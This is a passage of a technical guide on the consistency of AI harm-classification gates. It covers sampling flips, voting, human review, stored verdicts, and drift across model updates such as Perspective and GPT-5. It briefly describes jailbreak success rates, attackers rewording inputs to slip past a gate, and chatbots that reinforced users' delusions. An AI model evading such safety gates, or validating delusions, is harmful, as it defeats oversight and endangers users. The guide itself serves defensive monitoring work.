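Each test below changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed. Running the tests on inputs whose judgments have already flipped is efficient, but the resulting rates won't apply to ordinary traffic.

The effects of the sources of variation don't add up to the total flip rate. If sampling makes two runs disagree half the time on some input, rounding errors can't make them disagree any more often. Removing sampling may then reveal flips caused by rounding.

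The batch test requires control of the server, so it works only for models that the operator can download. With a commercial service, any flips that remain at temperature zero, with one item per prompt and correct parsing, come from the provider's system. The customer can't change the rounding or the routing, so it makes little practical difference which one is the cause.

| Test | Result | Likely source |
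|---|---|---|
| Repeat the inputs at temperature zero | Flips stop | Sampling |
| Put the same saved explanation before every verdict | Flips stop | Reasoning before the verdict |
| Give each item its own prompt | Flips stop | Other items in the prompt |
| On one machine at temperature zero, run inputs alone, then in batches | Flips appear only in batches | Rounding |
| Label the same saved answer repeatedly | Labels differ | The labelling model |
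| Run the same model and settings on different hardware | Verdicts differ between machines but not on either one | Hardware |
| Compare the provider's stated reasons for ending replies | Flips coincide with blocked replies | An added filter |
| Read the saved replies behind the flips | Replies agree but extracted verdicts differ | Parsing code |

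## Reducing variation with fixed settings, votes and human review

The easiest way to reduce flips is to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. If that isn't possible or isn't enough, the operator can use the model's probability for a verdict instead of the word it outputs, take several verdicts on each input, send doubtful cases to a person, or store the first verdict and reuse it.

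### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to zero stops the sampling and adds nothing to the cost of a call. In Larsen's refusal tests, it cut the average flip rate from 19.4% to 7.8%. The remaining flips come from rounding and the rest of the system, and an operator who runs the model can also remove those caused by rounding.

Many of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit the temperature from requests because some values return an error. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, says OpenAI's reasoning models generally reject such settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort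 is "none". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still offer "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

A compulsory temperature can have a large effect on repeatability. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models that grade written work against lists of criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had to run at a temperature of 1, gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 gradings. Most of the gradings had three or more possible grades, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between "harmful" and "safe".

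An operator who can't set the temperature can often still lower the reasoning effort. Shorter reasoning gives two runs fewer places to diverge, and it may not reduce accuracy much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers right or wrong against a known solution. Accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low effort. They didn't measure flips between identical runs, so an operator would have to test whether lower effort reduces them. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2's thinking counts toward the limit on reply length, so a gate that leaves room for only a one-word verdict may get no verdict.

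Temperature zero can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed less with human ratings when sampling was off.

Setting the temperature to zero can also hide near-ties. A harmful request with a 0.52 probability of "safe" looks as settled as a harmless one with 0.98, although a slight rewording of the policy could reverse its verdict. To find such inputs, the operator can run the test set ten times at a temperature of 1, even if the live gate runs at zero. All ten runs would agree 82% of the time for the request at 0.98, but only about 0.2% of the time for the one at 0.52.

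A fixed seed can in effect set a threshold that nobody chose. If the judge writes only its verdict and every call uses the same seed, the computer draws the same number each time. If that number is 0.88, the judge writes "harmful" only when that word's probability is above 0.88. The cleaners question, with a 0.7 probability of "harmful", then gets through every time. Fixed seeds are useful for reproducing a test but are a poor way to reduce variation in a live gate.

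### Reading the probability instead of a word

If the software can read the probability that the model gives to "harmful", it doesn't need to sample the verdict. The near-tie shows up as a score of 0.48, and the operator can choose the threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read the probabilities, and models of Jev's type return nothing else, but commercial reasoning models often don't provide them. A third forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an OpenAI error message stating that reasoning models don't support this output, although one user still got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. Even when available, probabilities are a poor guide if the judge writes an explanation first.

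Scores still vary a little between runs. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked Jev the same questions five times, between 4% and 36% of the probabilities were identical in all five runs, depending on how they phrased the question. Perplexity's Decider, a newer model of the same type, returned identical probabilities in two runs a few minutes apart. Because the variation is small, judgments flip only when scores are near the threshold, and people can check those inputs.

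### Several verdicts from one model

When the operator can get only words, the gate can call the judge several times and combine the answers. The usual rule follows the majority. An input with flag probability q gets at least two "harmful" verdicts out of three with probability:

3q² − 2q³

The table compares five rules on a harmful input the judge usually flags, a harmful input it usually misses, and a harmless input it rarely flags.

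| Rule: stop the input if | Harmful, q = 0.9 | Harmful, q = 0.4 | Harmless, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| At least two of three flag it | 97.2% | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five flag it | 99.1% | 32% | Under 0.01% |
| Any of three flags it | 99.9% | 78% | 5.9% |
| At least two of five flag it | Over 99.9% | 66% | 0.4% |

A majority vote makes each input more likely to get the verdict it already gets most often. Compared with a single run, it catches a harmful input more often when q is 0.9 but less often when q is 0.4. Stopping when any of three runs flags the input nearly doubles detection of the difficult input but almost triples false alarms. That trade-off is reasonable for a public chatbot that must not explain how to make weapons, but bad for an agent that takes 1,000 harmless steps in each task.

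Requiring two flags out of five runs is a good compromise that operators could easily overlook. It beats a single run in all three columns, catching 66% of the difficult input with a fifth of the false alarms. It does less well on harmless inputs that are difficult to judge. A harmless question with a q of 0.4 would be flagged 66% of the time instead of 40%, because the rule treats it the same as a harmful question with that q.

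Majority votes need many runs when the verdict is close. The cleaners question has a q of 0.7, so a majority vote of three runs stops it 78% of the time and a vote of five stops it 84% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 15 runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports similar numbers from data. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and the least stable questions needed 15.

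Voting works very well against purely random misses. A majority of three cuts the erratic gate's miss rate from 1% to 0.03%, and the share of harmful inputs that get through at least once in 100 submissions from 63% to 3%. Voting doesn't help the mixed gate, because the majority of three 50/50 judgments is still wrong half the time.

Taking the majority of three runs costs less than three times as much as one run, because the gate can make two calls at once and a third only if they disagree. If they disagree on 0.6% of inputs, the average is just over two calls per input, and most users wait no longer than they would for one call. In the grading tasks of Rao and Callison-Burch, 1,000 verdicts cost about 1 cent from Jev, 37 cents from GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.11 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those prices, a second call on each of the shop's 102,000 questions a year would cost between about $1 and $420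 a year.

Voting also relaxes the requirement on a single run. With a majority vote of three independent runs, the agent that can delete company data would need a q of only 0.982 on harmful actions, instead of 0.999, and could have a q as high as 0.004 on harmless steps, instead of 0.00005. These figures assume that every miss is random, but many misses recur when the same action is judged again.

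### Repeated runs share the model's mistakes

If a judge misunderstands a request, it will probably misunderstand it again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors are correlated when it votes several times on the same input at a temperature of 0.7. On their scale, 0 means an error in one vote doesn't make an error in the next more likely, and 1 means the votes on an input are all right or all wrong. Qwen3 judges scored between 0.944 and 0.972 on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The smallest was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

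MiniMax judges had lower correlations, around 0.7, so how much voting can help depends on the model. Yang and colleagues predicted the results of voting closely once they accounted for the correlation. Their median prediction error on the misleading comparisons was 0.8 percentage points, down from 7.8 when they assumed the votes were independent.

Without labelling any examples, an operator can find an upper limit on how much voting could improve accuracy. With two possible verdicts and independent runs, a majority vote of any size can raise accuracy by at most the rate at which two runs disagree, and a majority of three by at most half that rate. The disagreement rate estimated earlier for a gate with some borderline traffic was 0.6%, so three votes would add less than 0.3 percentage points. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives tighter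 upper and lower limits from the accuracy of single calls and how often two calls on the same example are both right.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had four models answer questions about legal documents. Voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, with some votes correcting an error and others overruling a right answer. *Rating Roulette* reports better results for voting. A majority of three was more accurate than the average single run and, for two models, more accurate than the best single run.

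A gain of 0.3 points can still be worth paying for, because it may remove all the random error that puts an agent's gate over its limit. Extra votes waste money with an estimator such as Qwen3Guard, which seems to miss the same 5% of harmful requests every time.

### Votes from different models

Using different models is the obvious way to get votes with different mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this by having models rate toxicity from 1 to 7 and comparing the results with human ratings. Groups of three models had 18.6% less bias than a single model when all three used the same prompt and scale, and 34.6% less when the prompts and scales could also differ. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. Combining one model's ratings on three different scales reduced bias by only 4.6%, after the researchers excluded a scale that gave unusual results.

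Bias here is the average difference from the human ratings over all sentences. A model that rates everything slightly too high can therefore cancel one that rates everything too low, even if both misread the same sentence. A gate needs models that catch each other's misses on single inputs, which is harder to achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at how three language models had judged 84 of the items on which Jev was most confidently wrong. In 96% of cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Groups of judges were not reliably more accurate than the best single judge. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed groups did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

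Different models can also share the same bias. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that language models approved too readily when checking feedback on 366 school programming exercises. A majority vote of 14 models kept much of that bias, and a rule that let a minority of objections overturn the majority did better. Flagging an item when it gets two flags out of five is a rule of this kind.

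The operator should therefore choose a second model by comparing its misses with the first model's on labelled harmful inputs, regardless of vendor or design. Suppose each model misses 5% of harmful inputs. If their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of harmful inputs get past both. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's misses, 3% get past both, which is still better than 5% but twelve times the rate for unrelated misses. A gate that stops when either model raises a flag will also stop on both models' false alarms.

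The second model can be cheap. Waibl and colleagues found that closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised classifiers for detecting jailbreaks, so a gate that already uses such a model could include a classifier for little extra cost.

### Sending scores near the threshold to a person

The best evidence for human review comes from a repeat study that Rao and Callison-Burch ran in September 2026. They had Jev judge 819 pairs of a student's chemistry answer and a grading criterion, five times each, and counted a criterion as met if its probability was at least 0.5. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all for pairs whose average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold.

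Verdicts in the same range were also the least accurate. When the probability was within 0.1 of the threshold, Jev was wrong 46% of the time on a larger set of chemistry answers and 49% on checks of chatbots' health advice. When the probability was at least 0.4 away, it was wrong less than 10% of the time. None of these tests involved harm moderation, so an operator would have to repeat the study on the gate's own traffic. If harm scores behave similarly, a person who reviews the middle range will see nearly all the flips and the cases where the estimator is little more accurate than guessing.

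With a threshold of 0.5, the gate could allow anything below 0.4, stop anything above 0.6 and send the rest to a person. An input can then go from allowed to stopped only if its score rises by more than 0.2 between runs, which is almost seven standard deviations in the earlier example. Decisions still flip at the edges of the band, so an input that averages 0.40 will go to review on about half of its runs and be allowed on the others. That matters less than a flip between allowing and stopping.

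The review workload depends on the share of traffic in the band, which the operator can measure by scoring a month of logged inputs. If 1% of the shop's 102,000 questions fall in it, someone has to review about three a day, which takes 51 hours a year at three minutes each. At 5%, that rises to 14 a day and 255 hours a year. A forum can hold a post until someone has read it, but a customer won't wait in a chat, so the shop also needs a default reply for the meantime, such as a standard warning against mixing cleaners.

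For an agent, the same band would interrupt work too often. If even 0.1% of steps fell in it, most 1,000-step tasks would stop for review at least once. The operator can limit review to actions that are hard to undo. If each task has 20 such actions and 1% of them fall in the band, about 18% of tasks need a review.

A gate without scores can send an input to a human reviewer when its votes split. If it makes two calls per input and they disagree 0.6% of the time, the shop has about 600 reviews a year. This is a weaker filter than a score, because a harmful question with a 0.4 chance of being called harmful on each call (q = 0.4) has a 36% chance of getting two "safe" verdicts and going through without review.

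Human reviewers don't always agree either. The people who rated toxicity for Vaugrante and Hagendorff had an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.86 when they rated how positive or negative a sentence was. Two reviewers may well make different decisions about the same borderline text. Operators can avoid this by recording each decision and applying it when the same text comes back.

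Some operators will want to send the middle range to a stronger model instead of to a person. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this and found that it mainly saved money compared with using the stronger model for everything. With fallback models from the vendors' cheaper lines, this approach beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, because the second model was often wrong on the same items as the first.

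Sending a band of uncertain scores to human reviewers won't catch confident mistakes. If the estimator gives a dangerous question a score of 0.05, nobody will see it unless the operator also has people check a random sample of the questions the gate allows.

### Storing the first verdict

A gate can store its verdicts and return the stored one whenever exactly the same input arrives again. This prevents every flip on identical text, whatever the cause, and saves the cost of a second call. It also stops users from getting a different verdict by resubmitting the same text.

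Storing verdicts is risky because the first verdict is one random draw, which the gate then reuses for every copy. A harmful text with a q of 0.9 has a 10% chance of being judged "safe" the first time, and every later copy then gets through. If 10,000 copies of a scam message arrive, the erratic gate with a store has a 1% chance of letting them all through and otherwise lets through none. The average is the same as without a store, but the worst case is much worse. It therefore makes sense to take several votes before storing a verdict, to store nothing from the review band until a person has decided, and to let staff correct stored verdicts.

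Some gates could store only "harmful" verdicts, so that one flag blocks a text permanently. A text with a 90% chance of being flagged on each submission (q = 0.9) would then get through 0.11 times on average, however often people submit it. Without stored verdicts, it would get through about 10 times in 100 submissions. The rule would also tend to block harmless questions that people ask often. One with a q of 0.02 has an 87% chance of being permanently blocked within 100 submissions.

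The gate should reuse a stored verdict only if everything that could affect it matches, including the conversation so far, the policy, the model version and the settings. Matching on the text alone is especially risky for agents. A harmless command such as "run cleanup.sh" may become destructive if someone edits the file. For such actions, the gate should either include the file's contents in the comparison or request a new verdict each time.

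Stored results also don't cover near-copies. A user who adds a full stop gets a new run and another chance to pass the gate. The gate can be set to ignore spacing and punctuation, but it can't recognise every rewording, so its resistance to a patient attacker still depends on how likely the estimator is to flag each attempt.

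## How harm scores have changed after updates

The best evidence of drift between model versions comes from researchers who scored the same texts twice, months or years apart. Studies of how chatbots' own replies changed are weaker evidence about harm estimators, because a chatbot can become more cautious without judging any text differently. They still matter to an operator whose gate checks a chatbot's answers.

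### Perspective's scores in 2020 and 2023

The clearest case is Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that large publishers built it into their comment systems.

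*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used the Perspective service in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The collection's creators had split each sentence into an opening and a continuation, and had scored both with Perspective by September 2020.

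| | Scored by September 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings (score above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic openings | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of openings | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The number of openings judged toxic fell by 46%. About 10,000 verdicts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which together is roughly one verdict in ten.

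Some of these flips were clearly corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several of the openings whose scores rose most contained obscene words in unusual forms, which the older version had missed. But these examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction. The collection's labels came from Perspective itself, so the rescoring can't show how many of the 10,000 openings had been false alarms and how many were abusive texts that the new version missed.

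The choice of sentences probably exaggerated the drop. The creators took 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range, although far less than a quarter of ordinary text scores in the top range. Selecting high-scoring sentences also picks up many harmless ones that the old version had overrated, like the one about the football club, and almost any other version would score those lower. The change would probably have been smaller on an operator's own traffic.

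Scores did fall on texts that nobody had selected in this way. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that other researchers had published only months before. Their measure was the highest score among 25 continuations of the same opening, averaged over many openings. It fell from 0.332 to 0.236, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

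### Why a better model can still break a threshold

Even if every change in Perspective had been a correction, a threshold from 2020 would have selected a different share of texts in 2023. In the original collection, a quarter of the full sentences scored 0.75 or more. After the rescoring, only 5% did, and the top quarter began at about 0.50. A forum that wanted people to review the highest-scoring quarter of such texts would have had to lower its threshold from 0.75 to about 0.50. With the old threshold, the review queue would have shrunk by four-fifths, and the staff couldn't have told from its length alone whether the missing texts were false alarms or abuse.

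Perspective also scores narrower attributes, and these shifted by different amounts, so one correction wouldn't have repaired every threshold. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for "threat", 0.097 for "toxicity" and 0.046 for "flirtation". For comparison, the illustrative agent gate described earlier needed a new threshold after a drop of only 0.023 near its harm limit.

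Mixing old and new scores can also distort rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective rated their writing toxic. It scored each model's writing once and kept the result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved texts in April 2023, the share of toxic writing changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved up from 35th place to 23rd. HELM was only about six months old at the time, so its older scores had gone out of date within that period.

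An operator makes the same mistake by comparing this month's flag rate with last year's if the model has changed in between.

### What Perspective's closure leaves behind

Jigsaw will end Perspective's service on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw had retrained the model without letting users select an earlier version, so nobody could reproduce old scores even before the closure, and recent scores will also be impossible to check after it.

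Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets as a record. An operator replacing Perspective can score some of these texts with another estimator and find the threshold that blocks a similar set. The operator can't reuse the old threshold because Perspective's scores have no fixed meaning outside Perspective. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object to a text, or that 70% of texts with that score are harmful.

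The archive contains record identifiers instead of texts, so the operator has to get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Public datasets may also be very different from a particular forum's traffic. It would be better for the operator to score a large sample of the forum's own comments and keep the results, but this is possible only until the closing date. The results would show what the old filter used to stop, although people would still have to judge which of its decisions were right.

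### OpenAI's moderation model

Hartmann and colleagues see the dependence on Perspective repeated with OpenAI's moderation service, which is also free and also keeps the same name when its model changes. What happened with Perspective gives operators reason to expect that they will have to recalibrate, as OpenAI warns.

Using the overall yes or no instead of the scores doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI can adjust its cut-offs when it changes the model, which may keep that answer steadier than the scores, but the operator can't see or undo the adjustment. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. Drift matters less when high scores go to a human reviewer than when they trigger automatic blocking, but both approaches miss a harmful text whose score has fallen below the threshold.

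Scores can also change because of a fault. OpenAI's incident report *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023) shows that the service gave wrong scores from 19 September 2023 until the next morning, when OpenAI returned to "a previous working version". The report doesn't give the size or direction of the errors. The return to an earlier version suggests that a recent change had caused them.

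Customers received both the fault and the repair without doing anything. But a gate that stores its verdicts would have kept the wrong ones after the repair. If the model's name stayed the same throughout, checking it before reusing verdicts wouldn't have helped, and the operator would have had to delete everything stored during those hours.

### Twenty-two systems over six months

Perspective's record covers one service over more than two years. Waibl and colleagues offer a broader but shorter comparison. They set their results for harmful requests and harmful answers beside a single run from about six months earlier. Of the 22 systems with an earlier value, 17 were within two percentage points of their old detection rate on requests, and 16 of 22 were on answers. That left 11 larger moves:

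| System | Requests (points) | Answers (points) | Cause, according to the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | +9.0 | +9.5 | Their code for reading verdicts |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.9 | +4.0 | Their code for reading verdicts |
| ShieldGemma 2B | −6.5 | −8.6 | They set the temperature to 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | +7.0 | They stopped counting refusals as misses |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | – | −3.2 | Their code for reading verdicts |
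| Lakera Guard | – | +7.8 | Probably a vendor update |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | – | Unknown |
| GPT-5 nano | −3.0 | – | Unknown |

Eight of the 11 came from the testers' own changes. This is reassuring about providers, but it should concern operators, who often update their parsing code or settings at the same time as the model. If the detection rate then changes, they can't tell which update was responsible.

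ShieldGemma's result is a problem for operators who set the temperature to zero to reduce flips. A likely explanation is that the model gave many harmful texts a probability of "harmful" slightly below one half. Sampling would then flag some of them by chance, while at temperature zero the model would miss them every time. The verdicts become more repeatable, but the gate misses more harmful texts, so an operator who changes the temperature needs to measure detection again.

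After an update, Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught more harmful answers, but its false-alarm rate on harmless requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. It wrongly stopped 13 more of the 300 harmless requests in the test. Whether the update is an improvement therefore depends on how an operator uses the service. An operator who checks only answers may prefer the updated version, but one who has people review every stopped request would have about 27% more false alarms to read, and would have to raise the threshold or hire more reviewers.

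GPT-5.2's drop is too large to be random variation. The model caught about 47 fewer of the 1,100 harmful requests, while its count varied by only about five between identical runs. If the earlier figure is comparable, the model went from missing about 6% of harmful requests to missing 10.5%. The earlier run used somewhat different settings, which may have contributed. Waibl and colleagues attribute the change to the provider, though they could not identify a cause.

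Even the systems that stayed within two points may have changed too much for some gates. In the earlier example, the shop could let through at most 50 harmful questions a year, and consistent errors already let through 40. A two-point drop on 1,000 harmful questions would let through 20 more, bringing the total to 60. The comparison also covers only totals, so it can miss changes in individual judgments that cancel each other out.

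### A dated model name and a vanished result

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) offers limited evidence that a result can reverse even when the model's name includes a version date. Liu used GPT-4o, under the name "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", as a judge in a task unrelated to harm. An AI agent chose among 11 styles of answering, the judge compared each answer with a standard one, and the agent then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task affected the agent's choices on another.

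The effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update by OpenAI.

Other explanations are plausible. Liu reached the model through a reseller, which may have served a different model or had a fault. When Liu repeated the test through another reseller on 27 June, the effect returned, at 0.99. Exact zeros in all eight runs are also suspicious. If the judge's replies had stopped arriving and the software had skipped the failed calls, the agent's preferences would not have changed and the measure would have been zero. A separate GPT-4o test in the same paper produced an accuracy of exactly zero, which Liu excludes as a data artifact.

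The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated model. It does show why an operator should avoid having an extra company between the gate and the provider. If results change, that company is another possible cause, and it may not disclose its role.

### Why retraining alone changes verdicts

Providers usually update a classifier to change something, such as the definition of harm or the training examples. But some verdicts would change even if they retrained the same model on the same data.

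Training involves chance. Before it begins, the computer fills part of the model with random numbers, and it then shuffles the order of the examples. The random seed determines both. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested how much this matters by training one toxicity classifier 40 times and another 20 times, changing nothing but the seed. They discarded copies that were clearly less accurate than a published model of the same type, which left 35 and 16, and compared the verdicts of the remaining copies on four public datasets:

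| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Copies compared | 35 | 16 |
| Texts on which any two copies disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two copies | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The paper emphasises the larger figures, which matter to a person whose post is removed when an equally good model would have left it up. The lower figures are more useful to an operator facing one update, because an update replaces one copy with another. About 7–8% of verdicts on these texts would change, with no improvement in accuracy.

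The share of texts that have received both verdicts grows as updates accumulate. On the texts where copies of the first classifier disagreed, the average split was about 86 to 14. If each of those texts split that way, about 20% of all texts would have received both verdicts by the sixth version.

Moving the threshold can't undo this kind of change, though lowering it could recover much of the old behaviour when Perspective's scores fell across the board. If two versions are equally accurate and there are only two possible verdicts, each version is right on exactly half of the texts where they disagree. With 8.3% disagreement, the new version corrects about 42 verdicts in 1,000 and gets wrong about 42 that the old version got right. Any threshold that restores some of those correct verdicts will change others.

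These rates would probably be lower for a modern estimator on ordinary traffic. Most of the texts were chosen to be difficult, and the published version of the first classifier was right on only 58–68% of them in three of the four datasets. Both classifiers were also small by current standards. Disagreement was highest on texts that had divided human annotators.

However, the copies also disagreed about texts on which every annotator agreed, so an operator can't dismiss all such flips as borderline cases. The flips were also unevenly spread across subjects. With the first classifier, verdicts depended on the seed for about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men for their sex. With the second, Gomez and colleagues found that racist texts were more than twice as likely as sexist ones to get conflicting verdicts. An update that leaves overall accuracy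 unchanged can therefore give one group of users many more unexplained reversals than another.

### When the chatbot itself changes

Chatbots' replies can change even more than classifiers' scores. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then graded the replies for negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as suggesting professional help.

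They ran the test on "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with an earlier project that had used the same prompts in mid-August. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by roughly ten to one, but by October the balance had reversed. The October margin depends on who grades the responses, since two human graders put positive behaviours ahead by only about 2.6 to one.

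Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. But an older OpenAI model, tested the same way on both occasions, behaved about the same, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" refers to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI had updated that version on 3 October.

This update is the probable cause, although Kirgis and colleagues don't make the connection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October on prompts OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The share of acceptable replies to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. For users at risk of becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Eleven other categories changed much less, and one of these, extremism, got slightly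 worse.

By OpenAI's measure, this was a large and deliberate improvement, but it made every safety test from August out of date. OpenAI published the comparison on 27 October, more than three weeks after the new version went live. It tested what the model writes, not how it labels other people's texts, so an operator who used the model as a judge can't determine from OpenAI's figures whether the verdicts changed too.

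Updates can also make one model safer and another less safe. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4 answered 21.0% of sensitive questions in March and 5.0% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2.0% to 8.0%. A well-known role-play jailbreak got direct answers from GPT-4 in 78% of attempts in March and 31% in June, but GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%.

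Some difference between two tests is normal even if the model stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen and colleagues retested the same version, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. GPT-4's drop of 16 points is well outside that range. GPT-3.5's rise of six points is less certain, although random changes in individual answers usually cancel out in the total.

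Providers still update models without changing the names developers use to access them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the model available to developers as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" on 10 February 2026. OpenAI presented the update as an improvement in tone and clarity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not a huge change". Operators can't assume that such an update leaves safety behaviour unchanged, because training a model for one purpose can affect its other behaviour.

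Kaplan's experiments show that testing can miss this kind of side effect. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved the same as after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An operator who tests a new version at one reasoning setting, then lowers the setting to save money or reduce flips, may release a change that the test didn't detect.

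When a gate checks a chatbot's answers, an update to the chatbot can change the share of stopped answers that are harmful, even if the estimator stays the same. Suppose the gate catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, 83% of the answers the gate stops are harmful. If an update reduces harmful answers to 1%, only 49% of the stopped answers are harmful. Reviewers would see about half of the stops as mistakes and might conclude that the estimator had become too strict. If they then raised the threshold, the gate would miss a larger share of harmful answers, and they would notice the problem only when a later update made harmful answers more common again.

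## Detecting a changed model and approving the gate again

An operator approves a specific combination of model, the system that runs it, policy prompt, settings and threshold. The approval lapses when any of these changes, and the provider can change several of them. To keep an approval valid, the operator needs as much control over the version as the provider offers, a test that detects unannounced changes, and a procedure for deciding whether a changed gate can stay in service.

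### What a version name guarantees

A downloaded model gives the operator the most control, because its weights change only if someone replaces the file. Its verdicts can still change when the operator moves it to different hardware or software. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, measured this kind of change by marking a small Llama model's answers to about 25,000 benchmark questions as right or wrong. Running the same command twice changed 1.3% of the marks. Using a different type of chip, a different number of chips or a different serving program changed 2.4–2.8%, although accuracy didn't fall significantly in any of these tests. An operator who holds the weights should therefore also keep the serving software and hardware the same.

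Some hosting companies come close to this level of control. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine model providers and seven hosts disclose about changes. One host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash (a code computed from its contents) and keeps old deployments available. An unchanged hash means the deployed model is the same.

A pinned model name does not guarantee that results will stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five providers and one host. Four offer pinned names, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will stay the same. That promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which could change a harm judge's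 results considerably. OpenAI states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

A moving name guarantees that a model will respond, but not which one. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases in 19 months. Even a name that includes a version number may not be pinned. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, so customers' software received no error.

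The operator should use a pinned model name if one is available and log the model name returned with each reply. If that name changes, the gate should raise an alarm. This check is free but misses any change the provider makes without changing the name.

### Notice periods and disclosure

Facchini also compared how much notice companies promise before they retire a generally available model with how much they have given:

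| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for a dated GPT-4.1 |
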